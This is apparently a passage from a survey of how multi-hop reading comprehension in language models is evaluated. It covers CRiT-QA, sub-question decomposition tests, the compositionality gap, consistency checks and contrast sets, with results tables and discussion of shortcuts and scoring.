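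In *CRiT-QA*, published in July 2026, Yun and colleagues changed the passages but kept the questions the same. They started with MuSiQue because it lists the steps behind each question. A language model replaced the result of every step with an invented one and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. The names in the question and the relations between the facts stayed the same. For the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", the new text might say that the first president was Tomas Halupe and that Erik Shivolo succeeded him, both of whom are invented.

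Yun and colleagues then added one false chain for each step of the question, each leaving the true chain at a different step. In the Namibia example, one false chain might start with the country's first prime minister instead of its first president. Another might start correctly with Halupe as president but continue to his deputy instead of his successor. Every false result has the same type as the true one, so a model can't pick out the answer by type alone.

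To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers tested two models on each version of the text and instructed them to answer using only that text. The table gives the exact-match (EM) scores.

| Text supplied with the question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Supporting paragraphs with invented facts | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |
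| No text | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell about 8 points with the invented facts and about 3 with the false chains. When the facts changed, its F1 fell even further, from 73.99 to 62.02, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain the loss.

The figure of 47.74 is doubtful, however. In their main results, Yun and colleagues report a score of 44.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same complete test. Their breakdown by number of steps supports the lower figure, since Gemini scored 44.89 on two-step questions, 45.13 on three-step questions and 40.74 on four-step questions, and no average of these can reach 47.74. If 44.27 is correct, the false chains lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points instead of 3, which is still less than the invented facts did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two sets of results agree.

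The main results also compare CRiT-QA with the standard datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.86 on MuSiQue and 40.25 on CRiT-QA, and GPT-4o scored 47.66 and 39.59. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.46 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, almost 30 points more than on CRiT-QA. Yun and colleagues say the comparison is not strict, because the datasets differ in structure. The difference from 2WikiMultiHopQA in particular doesn't measure the effect of invented facts or false chains, because MuSiQue, which was changed to make CRiT-QA, was already harder.

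All ten models in the main results did worst on four-step questions. But four-step questions come with four false chains and two-step questions with two, so the decline may be due to the longer reasoning, the extra false text or both.

The newest models that Yun and colleagues tested date from 2025. Later models may do much better, as they did on Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions, which also combined invented facts with false paths.

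### Conflict with remembered facts

Both models scored zero on CRiT-QA without any text, so they could not have recalled the invented answers. Their memory could still have interfered. For example, a model that has learned that Sam Nujoma was Namibia's first president may still use Nujoma when the passage names somebody else.

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) designed a test without this conflict. They generated thousands of linked documents about an invented world, then made a second set with the same sentences but real names. Geoffrey Hinton in one set is Caleb Ardent in the other, and Toronto is Metrovale, so the University of Toronto is the University of Metrovale. Names in the questions change too, so Ryan Reynolds in "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" becomes Derek Veylan. Because Veylan is invented, models have learned nothing about him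 that the text could contradict.

Gu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2 Thinking. Without documents, the models scored around 20 F1 on questions with real names and close to zero on questions with invented ones. When given ten documents, the ones they needed plus distractors, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. The researchers suggest that familiar names had distracted the models from the text.

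Their result makes it unlikely that unfamiliar facts are inherently harder to combine. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore probably lost 8 points on CRiT-QA because the rewritten text contradicted what it had learned in training, contained flaws, or both.

A slight tendency to answer from memory could be enough to explain the lower scores on changed passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single text over their memory at least 94% of the time. If a model follows each changed fact 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them about 90% of the time when there are two and about 86% of the time when there are three. On CRiT-QA, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 14% of its original score when the facts changed, which is within the range this calculation predicts. This doesn't prove that memory was the cause, but it shows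 that a model could lose this much while still working through every step.

The quality of the writing also affects the size of the conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare statement of a changed fact with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated on it. All 31 models were more likely to follow the fluent passage than the bare statement. A clumsy rewrite can therefore lower a model's score by making the model less likely to follow the new fact, even if the fact is clear.

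Whether using memory instead of the passage counts as a reasoning failure depends on the test's purpose. The model did not follow an instruction to use only the text, which matters if people rely on it to read new documents. But it may still have carried out every reasoning step using a fact from memory, as it may when a paragraph is deleted.

### Trouble finding the evidence

Adding paragraphs also gives a model more to search through, and a model that can combine two facts may still fail because it misses one of them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, studied this by changing only where the evidence appears. Each question came with 18 documents, two of which the model needed. The researchers moved those two among the first six, middle six and last six positions. The facts and their wording stayed the same, so neither a conflict with memory nor a bad rewrite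 could explain a change in the score.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 two-step MuSiQue questions and on 402 questions from NeoQA, a multiple-choice dataset about invented news events. On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B answered 29.71% correctly when both documents were at the beginning and 18.67% when both were in the middle. When one was at the beginning and the other in the middle, it scored 21.54%, closer to the lower figure. They call this the weakest link effect, because the document in the worse position largely determines the result.

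The distance between the two documents mattered much less than their position in the text. Moving them apart within the same third of the text changed MuSiQue scores by about 1.9 points on average, while moving both to a different third changed them by 8.3. Position had a smaller effect on NeoQA, where the answer options may have helped the models find the relevant text.

Zhang and colleagues then told the models which two documents to use. When both documents were at the end of the text, this raised MuSiQue scores by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model, so much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hint may exaggerate this difficulty, because it also reduces the number of documents the model has to reason over from 18 to two.

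Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.28% with all 18 documents and 40.45% with just the two it needed. It still got more than half of the questions wrong with only those two, so finding the evidence was only part of the problem, although some of those errors come from strict scoring. Zhang and colleagues estimate that more lenient scoring would add roughly 8 to 15 points.

One of the models, Qwen3-8B, was much less sensitive to hints that pointed to the wrong documents when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. With this reasoning, it did at least as well on NeoQA with 18 documents as with two. On MuSiQue, correct hints still improved its score by about 3 to 5 points, so it still missed some evidence.

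However, written reasoning does not reliably protect models from distractors. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that reason before answering, and all seven scored lower on MuSiQue with the dataset's own distractors added. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0% to 67.2%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 85.0% to 64.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.3% to 37.4%. These scores count a question as correct if any of several attempts is correct, so they are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues or Yun and colleagues.

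Unrelated documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 2.3 points, so having more text to read was not its main problem. It is unclear why ordinary MuSiQue distractors lowered its score by 50 points when the purpose-built false chains in CRiT-QA lowered it by no more than 7. Because these results differ so much, neither figure is a good general estimate of how easily the model is misled.

### What the wrong answers can show

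A model's wrong answers sometimes show which of these causes lowered its score, though the lower score alone does not. On a CRiT-QA question, a model that reverted to memory would tend to give the real-world answer. A model that left the true chain would tend to give the answer at the end of a false one. Each false chain branches at a different step, so that answer would show where the model went wrong. A model that could not find the evidence might give an unrelated answer or none, and would improve if told where to look.

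Yun and colleagues report only how often the models were right, so their results can't be broken down this way. They also don't report how well people answer the rewritten questions. If a false chain accidentally supplied a second reasonable answer, or if a rewritten paragraph no longer gave quite the information the question required, careful readers would make the same mistakes as the models. Yun and colleagues mention a different flaw, which would make the test too easy. A language model wrote both the true and false paragraphs, and it may have left differences in style that another model could use to tell them apart.

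## Tests that ask the intermediate questions

A reader who takes the intended steps through the bonobo question has to work out which animal the Lomako reserve protects, and should be able to name it if asked. Researchers can therefore ask a model each sub-question separately, with the same passage, and compare those answers with its answer to the whole question. A model that gives the right former name but can't identify the animal the reserve protects may have taken a shortcut. Unlike tests that delete or rewrite text, this one leaves the passage unchanged, so it can't introduce contradictions or signs of editing.

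### Correct answers with wrong steps

Tang and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA. They generated the sub-questions with part of DecompRC, a question-answering system that Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*. This part predicts where to split a long question into two shorter ones. Human annotators then checked every example, corrected faulty sub-questions and answers, and removed questions that did not need two steps.

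Tang and colleagues asked a model in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. One of the paragraphs it was given describes *End of Days*, in which he plays such a detective. Another describes the band's song "Oh My God", which came out in 1999 on that film's soundtrack. A distractor paragraph describes *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film. The model correctly answered "1999". But when they asked it which film has Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective, it wrongly answered "True Lies". When they asked in what year the band performed a promo for *End of Days*, it again answered "1999".

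They tested DFGN, CogQA and DecompRC itself, all systems of the time. The table gives every combination of right and wrong answers for DFGN, scored by exact match.

| Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Share of the 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5% |
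| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 17.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16.5% |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly, but in 60.4% of those cases (35.1 of the 58.1 percentage points), it got at least one sub-question wrong. This failure rate was 50.4% for DecompRC, even though it was built to answer questions by splitting them up, and 49.8% for CogQA.

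Exact match counts some correct answers as wrong, which makes these failure rates too high, so Tang and colleagues also tried a looser rule. It counts an answer as correct if its F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 if either the answer or the reference contains the other. Under this rule, the failure rates fall to about 49% for DFGN, 38% for DecompRC and 39% for CogQA.

In the most common failure, the model got the first sub-question wrong and the second right. Word matching would produce this pattern because, as Tang and colleagues noticed, the second sub-question often closely resembles the text around the answer. For example, a model can use the words "Guns N' Roses" to find "1999" without identifying the film.

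### How much a wrong step proves

The same table contains some evidence that DFGN did use the steps. It got both sub-questions right for 39.6% of the whole questions it answered correctly, but only 11.7% of those it missed.

Most of that difference, however, comes from the second sub-question, which has the same answer as the whole question. DFGN answered the first sub-question correctly for 56% of the whole questions it got right and 52% of those it got wrong. For DecompRC the figures are 61% and 59%, and for CogQA 61% and 56%. Looser matching widens the differences to between 7 and 11 points. So whether a model could name the bridge entity was a poor guide to whether it would answer the whole question correctly. This is better evidence of shortcuts than the failure rate, because a model that is bad at short questions would also have a high failure rate.

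DFGN probably did have trouble with short questions. When it answered the whole question correctly, it still got the second sub-question wrong 30% of the time. That sub-question names the film, so it should be easier than the whole question whether a model reasons in steps or matches words. The unfamiliar form of the question most likely caused these errors, and it must also have caused some of the wrong answers to the first sub-question.

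A sub-question asked alone also lacks clues that the whole question provides. In the Schwarzenegger example, a reader of the whole question knows that the film is connected with Guns N' Roses, which points to *End of Days* rather than *True Lies*. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, found signs of this effect in a recent model. They had GPT-5.1 answer MuSiQue questions from memory. When they added the full list of sub-questions to the prompt, its accuracy rose only 0.4 points from 53.9%. When they asked the sub-questions one at a time, without showing the original question, its accuracy fell by 7.8 points. An early mistake is also harder to correct when the model sees only one step.

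In *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two models on both whole questions and sub-questions, so that the short questions would not be unfamiliar in form. UnifiedQA answered from memory, and RAG read a few passages. When RAG got only the second sub-question right, it still answered the whole question correctly 75% of the time, compared with 46% for UnifiedQA. Asked where the winners of American football's 2006 NFC championship play, one model correctly named the Seattle Seahawks' stadium, but when asked who had won, it said the Indianapolis Colts.

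Jiang and colleagues attribute such cases to shortcuts, but one of their examples has a more benign cause. A sub-question asks who led France in 2012, and the reference answer lists both Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. The model gave only Sarkozy, which counts as wrong. Sarkozy was the answer to the whole question, though, so the model had the name it needed.

Results also depend on the test conditions. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) gave the model T5 only the paragraphs it needed and marked its answers by hand. For the questions T5 got right, it also answered 85% of the sub-questions correctly, without having been trained on sub-questions. If its errors on the two steps were independent, about 28% of its correct answers would involve at least one wrong step. That is well below the 38 to 49%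 that Tang and colleagues found with looser matching, but their models were also given eight distractor paragraphs.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that, because a program wrote the sub-questions, poor ones may have distorted the earlier results. Any distortion was probably small, since annotators checked all 1,000 examples.

### The same test on language models

Wu and colleagues repeated the eight-way count for language models on the two-step questions in CofCA, whose passages contain invented facts. The table compares their results with those of Tang and colleagues. The middle column is the failure rate described above. The right-hand column shows the opposite problem, where the model gets both steps right but the whole question wrong. All figures use exact match.

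| Model | Correct answers with at least one wrong step | Wrong answers when both steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN (HotpotQA) | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| DecompRC (HotpotQA) | 50.4% | 8.7% |
| CogQA (HotpotQA) | 49.8% | 11.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (CofCA) | 57.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4 (CofCA) | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| o1-preview (CofCA) | 16.5% | 17.8% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the language models' scores are inflated, which fits GPT-3.5 much better than GPT-4. They point out that GPT-4 followed a fully correct chain on only 36.3% of the questions, but that is a share of all the questions, including those it got wrong. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the whole questions correctly, so more than four-fifths of its correct answers came with two correct steps.

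Even 18% may overstate GPT-4's use of shortcuts, because a model can get sub-questions wrong even when the easiest shortcuts have been removed. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) reused Tang and colleagues' sub-questions, but first discarded every question that their models could answer without both documents. A correct answer to one of the remaining questions should therefore require information from both. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, still got at least one sub-question wrong for 12% of the English questions it answered correctly.

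To study the cases where Gemma missed the first sub-question, Meng and colleagues deleted words from each document and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The document for the first step accounted for at least a third of the total effect. In most of the language combinations, it mattered more in these cases than when Gemma got every step right. Adding distractors on similar topics also lowered Gemma's scores sharply. So Gemma seems to have used the document even though it could not extract the bridge entity from it when asked. Meng and colleagues conclude that the model combines the documents without explicitly answering the sub-questions.

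Wrong first steps became more common when the documents were translated so that the languages no longer matched. Of the Chinese questions that Gemma answered correctly, it missed only the first sub-question in 33%. Some of these misses may be correct names given in the wrong language, which Gemma did more often with Chinese, Arabic and Russian questions.

### Correct steps with a wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure. A model correctly answered that Corona beer comes from Mexico and that Felipe Calderón was Mexico's president in 2011. But when asked who was president in 2011 of the country where Corona is made, it answered Juan Manuel Santos, the president of Colombia. RAG failed this way on 12% of the questions where it got both steps right, and UnifiedQA on 15%.

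Press and colleagues (2022) named this the compositionality gap, after finding that OpenAI's GPT-3 models often failed to combine facts they could state separately. As researchers now usually calculate it,

compositionality gap = questions with every step right but the whole wrong / questions with every step right.

The right-hand column of the table above shows this gap. Most studies of it test models on recalling facts, without a passage, so they show what a model can do with stored knowledge and give only indirect evidence of how it reads.

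In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models. One task goes from a national park to its country and then to that country's capital, so the answer for Mount Rainier is Washington, D.C. On four such tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the drop came among the smaller models, and the gap did not shrink between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

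The researchers' figures are probably higher than ordinary questions would give, because they did not write out the questions. They showed the model ten pairs of inputs and outputs, such as parks and capitals, from which it had to infer the relation. A model could get both facts about Mount Rainier right and still fail to infer that the task was to name a capital.

Wrong answers sometimes show how far a model got. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step chains. The models could recall almost every separate fact but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly in their first wording. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which is the result of the first step alone. Research on models' internal computation, reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not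 Enough* (2026), also finds that models often retrieve the bridge entity and then fail to use it.

### Whether the model really knew the steps

Researchers who measure the gap treat a model as knowing a fact if it has given the right answer once. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, object that the model may have been lucky, or may get the fact wrong when the wording changes. They therefore counted a fact as known only if the model stated it correctly under several wordings and also answered the matching sub-question. They tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates and the order of events.

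The stricter rule excluded 15 to 44% of the cases that the usual measure would have counted. But it lowered the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 points, so unreliable knowledge explained only part of the gap. Models with the same knowledge also failed at very different rates. On separate facts, about 88% of answers were stable for both Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes 3. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B got none of 17 wrong, while DeepHermes 3 got 9 of 19 wrong. These samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Yu and colleagues link it to training. Qwen3-8B was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers, while DeepHermes 3 was trained to imitate written reasoning. The two also started from different base models, which could explain some of the difference.

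The sub-questions also leave out part of the work. To say whether the telephone or powered flight came first, a model needs two dates and a comparison. The sub-questions cover the dates, but none tests whether the model can compare two dates it has been given. The longer questions require it to rank a whole set of events. Qwen3-8B failed 93% of the ranking questions with four facts, compared with 38% of the questions that required stepping forward through a sequence of the same length. Some apparent failures to combine facts may therefore be due to difficulty sorting them.

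Yu and colleagues also ran a version closer to reading comprehension, in which the prompt supplied invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers. Qwen2.5-7B answered every sub-question correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and in most of those 36 it still got the whole question wrong. They report a failure rate of 88.9% in their summary, but their results for the separate tasks add up to 28 failures, or 78%. Either figure is much higher than GPT-4's 25% on CofCA and suggests that supplying the facts does not by itself solve the problem for a small model.

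### Writing out the steps

A model that answers immediately has to combine the facts without writing anything down. *Omanic* tested how much this matters with 967 four-step questions that models must answer from memory. One question requires the model to identify who wrote the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), identify his country (Ireland), calculate how many committees of three can be formed from 7 candidates (35), and name the Irish party founded that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael). Each question and sub-question has four answer options.

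Even when the models got all four sub-questions right, they answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time without a chain of thought. Asking for one raised this by 21.9 points. The benefit shrank as the models got more sub-questions wrong, and disappeared when they got three of the four wrong. Written reasoning helped the models combine facts they knew but could not supply facts they lacked.

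The answer options make the 60% harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't know a step has a one-in-four chance of guessing it. Three of the models averaged about 67% on the last step when answering directly. If they either knew the answer or picked at random, they knew about 56% of the answers and guessed another 11% correctly. The same calculation for all four steps implies that a model that combined facts perfectly would score about 79% on these questions, not 100%. The observed 60% is well below that. With chain of thought the score was about 82%, so writing out the steps may have closed most of the gap.

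The choice of questions could also affect the result. The researchers say they dropped machine-written training questions that at least two of four small models answered correctly. If they also filtered the test questions this way, they would have favoured questions whose steps models find hard to combine.

Written reasoning also helped in other studies. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it cut the remaining failures to between a third and a fifth. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek's models, with a gap of 41% for the ordinary model and 31% for the reasoning model.

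With Gemma, however, a general instruction to think step by step only partly fixed the cases in which it answered both sub-questions correctly but the whole question incorrectly. Meng and colleagues then had it answer each sub-question in turn and showed it those answers before asking the whole question again. Its average F1 on these cases rose from 7.2 to 39.8, a large improvement but still a low score for a model that has just been shown its own correct answers to both sub-questions. Some of the remaining errors may come from the wording or language of the final answer.

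Practice at combining steps also helps. When Jiang and colleagues trained RAG only on single-step questions, it answered 34% of the whole questions correctly, compared with 60% after training on both kinds. When they added pairs of sub-questions joined end to end to the single-step training, it answered 54% correctly. The joined pairs don't resemble natural questions, so the model must have learned something about using one result in the next step, not just the usual phrasing of long questions.

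### Disagreement as a warning

Another test checks whether a model's answers are consistent, regardless of whether they are right. Jiang and colleagues had each model answer the first sub-question, inserted that answer into the second, and compared the model's answer to the second with its direct answer to the whole question. The two answers matched 65% of the time for RAG and 36% of the time for UnifiedQA. A model that always took the steps internally would give matching answers much more often, even when it had a fact wrong, because the same mistake would affect both answers.

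Madhwal and colleagues used this kind of disagreement as a sign that an answer may be wrong. They tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets, without giving them the passages. People had checked the sub-questions for each question. If a model's direct answer differed in meaning from the answer it reached through the sub-questions, they replaced the direct answer with "I don't know".

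On one set of questions, this method caught 90% of the wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%. A method that flags every answer would catch every error, so the share of correct answers it leaves unflagged also matters. Averaging that share with the share of wrong answers flagged gives 79% for GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 67% for asking the model whether it was sure. Random flagging would give 50%.

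Sub-questions helped weaker models answer correctly. They raised Llama 3.3's accuracy on that same set by about 27 points, from 45.5%, but barely changed GPT-5.1's accuracy and often lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. For the strongest models, the sub-questions were therefore mostly useful for checking answers.

The check can't detect a mistake that a model makes both when it answers directly and when it works through sub-questions. On the CRAG dataset, GPT-5.1 often repeated its errors, and asking the model whether it was sure worked better. When the two answers disagree, the check doesn't show which one to believe. Both answers were wrong in 67% of the disagreements Madhwal and colleagues examined in the strongest models. The method also needs a reliable list of sub-questions, and it used more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer.

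### Showing the steps to people

Xie and colleagues tested whether people could use the same information. They chose 100 HotpotQA questions, half of which T5 had answered correctly, and asked 50 participants to judge whether each answer was right without seeing the passage. With only the question and T5's answer, participants judged correctly 58.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seeing the sub-questions as well did not help. When they also saw T5's answers to the sub-questions, their accuracy rose to 63.5%.

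The improvement was real but small, and participants still misjudged more than a third of the answers. It depended on good sub-questions. Xie and colleagues repeated the study on 60 of the questions with sub-questions from three automatic systems, including DecompRC. Accuracy was between 53.1% and 58.3%, no better than in the main study without sub-questions.

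## Tests that score related questions together

Asking sub-questions checks a model's answer against the steps that should lead to it. Researchers can also ask two questions that differ in one detail and see whether the model gets both right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives an example from HotpotQA. The first question is which genus has more plant species, Marsilea or Brabejum, and the answer is Marsilea. The second is which has fewer, and the answer is Brabejum.

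Suppose a model always picks the genus named first. It answers the first question correctly but wrongly picks Marsilea again for the second. Over many such pairs, this model would get half the questions right but never both questions in a pair. Scoring by pair distinguishes it from a model that guesses at random, which would also get half the questions right but would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs.

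### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues call a test item and its small variants a contrast set. Most of the variants have a different correct answer from the original. A model is consistent on a set only if it answers every member correctly, so

consistency = contrast sets with every member right / all contrast sets.

Experts, ideally the people who built the dataset, write the variants by hand. They change as little as possible, so that a cue in the original remains but no longer leads to the right answer. They avoid looking at a model's answers while they write, because that would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. For DROP, three people took about 16 hours to write and check 947 variants in 623 sets.

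One DROP passage reports that the Spanish regained Bahia and Breda in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cadiz in the autumn. In the variant, they had repulsed the English the winter before, so the event mentioned second now happened first. A model that assumes events happened in the order the text mentions them will give the same answer for both passages and get one wrong. Other DROP edits replace a word in the question with its opposite, such as "shortest" with "longest", or add a reasoning step.

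A model typically fails a contrast set by keeping its answer when it should change it. Adversarial examples, such as Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, don't change the correct answer, so a model fails them by changing its own. The two tests therefore detect different faults, and a model can pass one and fail the other. For example, a model that always picks the first genus named would never change its answer because of a fake paragraph about plants.

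### How consistent a model should be by chance

Consistency is usually lower than accuracy on separate questions, even for a model that takes no shortcuts. As with the steps of a MuSiQue question, a model that gets each question right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets all *k* questions in a group right with probability *p*ᵏ. At 90% accuracy, that is 81% for pairs, 66% for groups of four and 28% for groups of twelve, so the same model could look reliable on one test and poor on another. Consistency scores are comparable only when the groups are the same size, and each score should be compared with the one that independent errors would give.

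A model will score above that figure if its errors cluster, for instance because it misreads a difficult passage and gets every question about it wrong. It will score below that figure if getting one question in a group right tends to go with getting another wrong, as with the model that always picks the first genus. Low consistency is therefore better evidence of a shortcut when it is lower than independent errors would produce.

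Johnson and Marasović turned this comparison into a measure for pairs. Suppose a test has *n* pairs and a model gets *a* of the 2*n* questions right. With 100 pairs and 150 correct answers, at least 50 pairs must be fully right, because the 50 wrong answers can spoil at most 50 pairs. At most 75 can be fully right. If every way of distributing the correct answers is equally likely, the probability of getting exactly *c* pairs fully right is

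P(*c*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*),

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. The first term chooses the pairs that are fully right. The second chooses the pairs with one right answer, and the power of two covers which of their two answers is the right one. The denominator counts all the ways to place *a* correct answers.

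Adding these probabilities up to the model's actual number of fully correct pairs gives a score called relative consistency. A value near 100% means that an equally accurate model would rarely be more consistent, and a value near zero means that it almost always would. On 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93%. A model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency is better at the task, but its relative consistency is only 37%.

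Johnson and Marasović applied the measure to Gardner and colleagues' results and found that two models with almost the same consistency had very different relative consistency. A reading model had a consistency of 17.6% and a relative consistency of 97.8%. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, had a consistency of 17.3% but a relative consistency close to zero. Its task was to determine, for example, whether "with" belongs to "talks" or "demanded" in "demanded talks with local US commanders" and "demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got about 55% of the separate sentences right, so its consistency would have been about 31% if its errors had been independent. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it almost always picked the same one of the two words, even when the rest of the phrase changed.

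The measure assumes that all questions are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue. Some pairs will be easy for any model and others hard, and this alone raises consistency. High relative consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons well.

### Results for fine-tuned readers

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, several of which test reading. Besides DROP, they include:

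- **Quoref**, in which the reader has to work out whom a pronoun or description refers to. Some edits add a step, for example by asking for a person's nationality instead of their name.
- **ROPES**, in which the reader applies a passage about causes and effects to a new situation. In one edit, a hormone that makes plants grow becomes one that makes them stop growing.
- **BoolQ**, which has yes/no questions. "Does the president live in the White House?" becomes "Did George Washington live in the White House?" The passage says that every president since John Adams has lived there, so the answer changes to no.

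The table gives the scores of one fine-tuned model per dataset. For DROP, Quoref and ROPES, the consistency score counts an answer as correct if its F1 is above 0.8. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the other scores, assuming that all sets are the same size and that F1 equals the share of correct answers.

| Dataset and score | Original questions | Variants | Average questions per set | Consistency | Consistency if errors were independent |
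|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 2.5 | 39.0% | about 31% |
| Quoref (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 2.7 | 29.9% | about 26% |
| ROPES (EM) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 2.0 | 17.6% | about 16% |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 5.8 | 59.0% | about 17% |

All four models were more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent, so their low consistency does not by itself indicate shortcuts. The fall in scores from the original questions to the variants is stronger evidence. It was almost 26 points on DROP, although the variants use nearly the same words and kinds of reasoning.

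Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the DROP variants by type of edit. The model scored 67.5 F1 where they added a reasoning step, 53.2 where they reversed part of the question's meaning, and 47.3 where they changed the order of events. An extra step should make a question harder for a reader who reasons in steps, while a change of order should make little difference. The model did better with an extra step than with a changed order, as it would if it relied on events appearing in order. But there were only 25 reordered questions and 38 with added steps, so some of the difference could be chance. The added steps also followed patterns that were common in DROP's training data, which would have made them easier for the model.

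The variants might also have been harder or less clear than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original questions and a variant of each from four of the datasets, and nobody answered questions they had written. On Quoref, they scored 95.2 on the originals and 88.4 on the variants. The model lost 15.1 points, so extra difficulty could explain almost half of its drop. On ROPES, the researchers lost 3 points and the model lost 15.2, so extra difficulty could explain only about a fifth.

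They did not run this check on BoolQ or on DROP, where scores fell the most. People score about 96 F1 on ordinary DROP questions, but that doesn't show how many of the 26 points they would also have lost on questions with an extra step.

### Language models on the same sets

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) tested two language models on the DROP contrast sets. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84.3 F1 on the original questions and was consistent on 53.5% of the sets. Llama-3.3-70B scored 70.9 F1 and was consistent on 35.5%.

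Llama was slightly less consistent than the fine-tuned model from 2020, but it was also less accurate on the originals. If the variants had been no harder than the originals and errors had been independent, consistency would have been about 57% for the fine-tuned model, 65% for o3-mini and 42% for Llama. The fine-tuned model fell 18 points short of these figures, o3-mini 11 or 12, and Llama 6 or 7. The language models therefore seem to have lost less on the variants, as expected if they depend less on DROP's particular cues. The comparison is rough, because the fine-tuned model's score comes from DROP's ordinary test questions and not just those that Gardner and colleagues edited.

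Gill and colleagues also had a language model write new questions and edits. Most of the models they tested did better on these than on the ones people had written.

CondaQA, a dataset about negation, shows more clearly how a model goes wrong, because each question comes with four versions of a passage. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". The question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. A paraphrase edit rewords the negation, so the answer stays yes. A scope edit changes what the negation covers. If only the automobile survives, for instance, the answer becomes no. The fourth version removes the negation.

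The table combines results from Gill and colleagues with scores for older fine-tuned models that Tan and Blanco (2026) list in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. The two sets come from different parts of CondaQA. The third column is the square of the second.

| Reader | Single questions | Expected for pairs if errors were independent | Original and paraphrase both right | Original and scope edit both right | All four right |
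|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.3% | 21% | 44.2% | 14.8% | 2.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 29% | 51.6% | 26.5% | 13.6% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-large | 66.7% | 44% | 64.0% | 43.7% | 30.2% |
| o3-mini | 71.5% | 51% | 67.3% | 51.5% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.8% | 60% | 78.1% | 51.0% | 36.2% |
| People | 91.9% | 84% | 93.6% | 86.5% | 81.6% |

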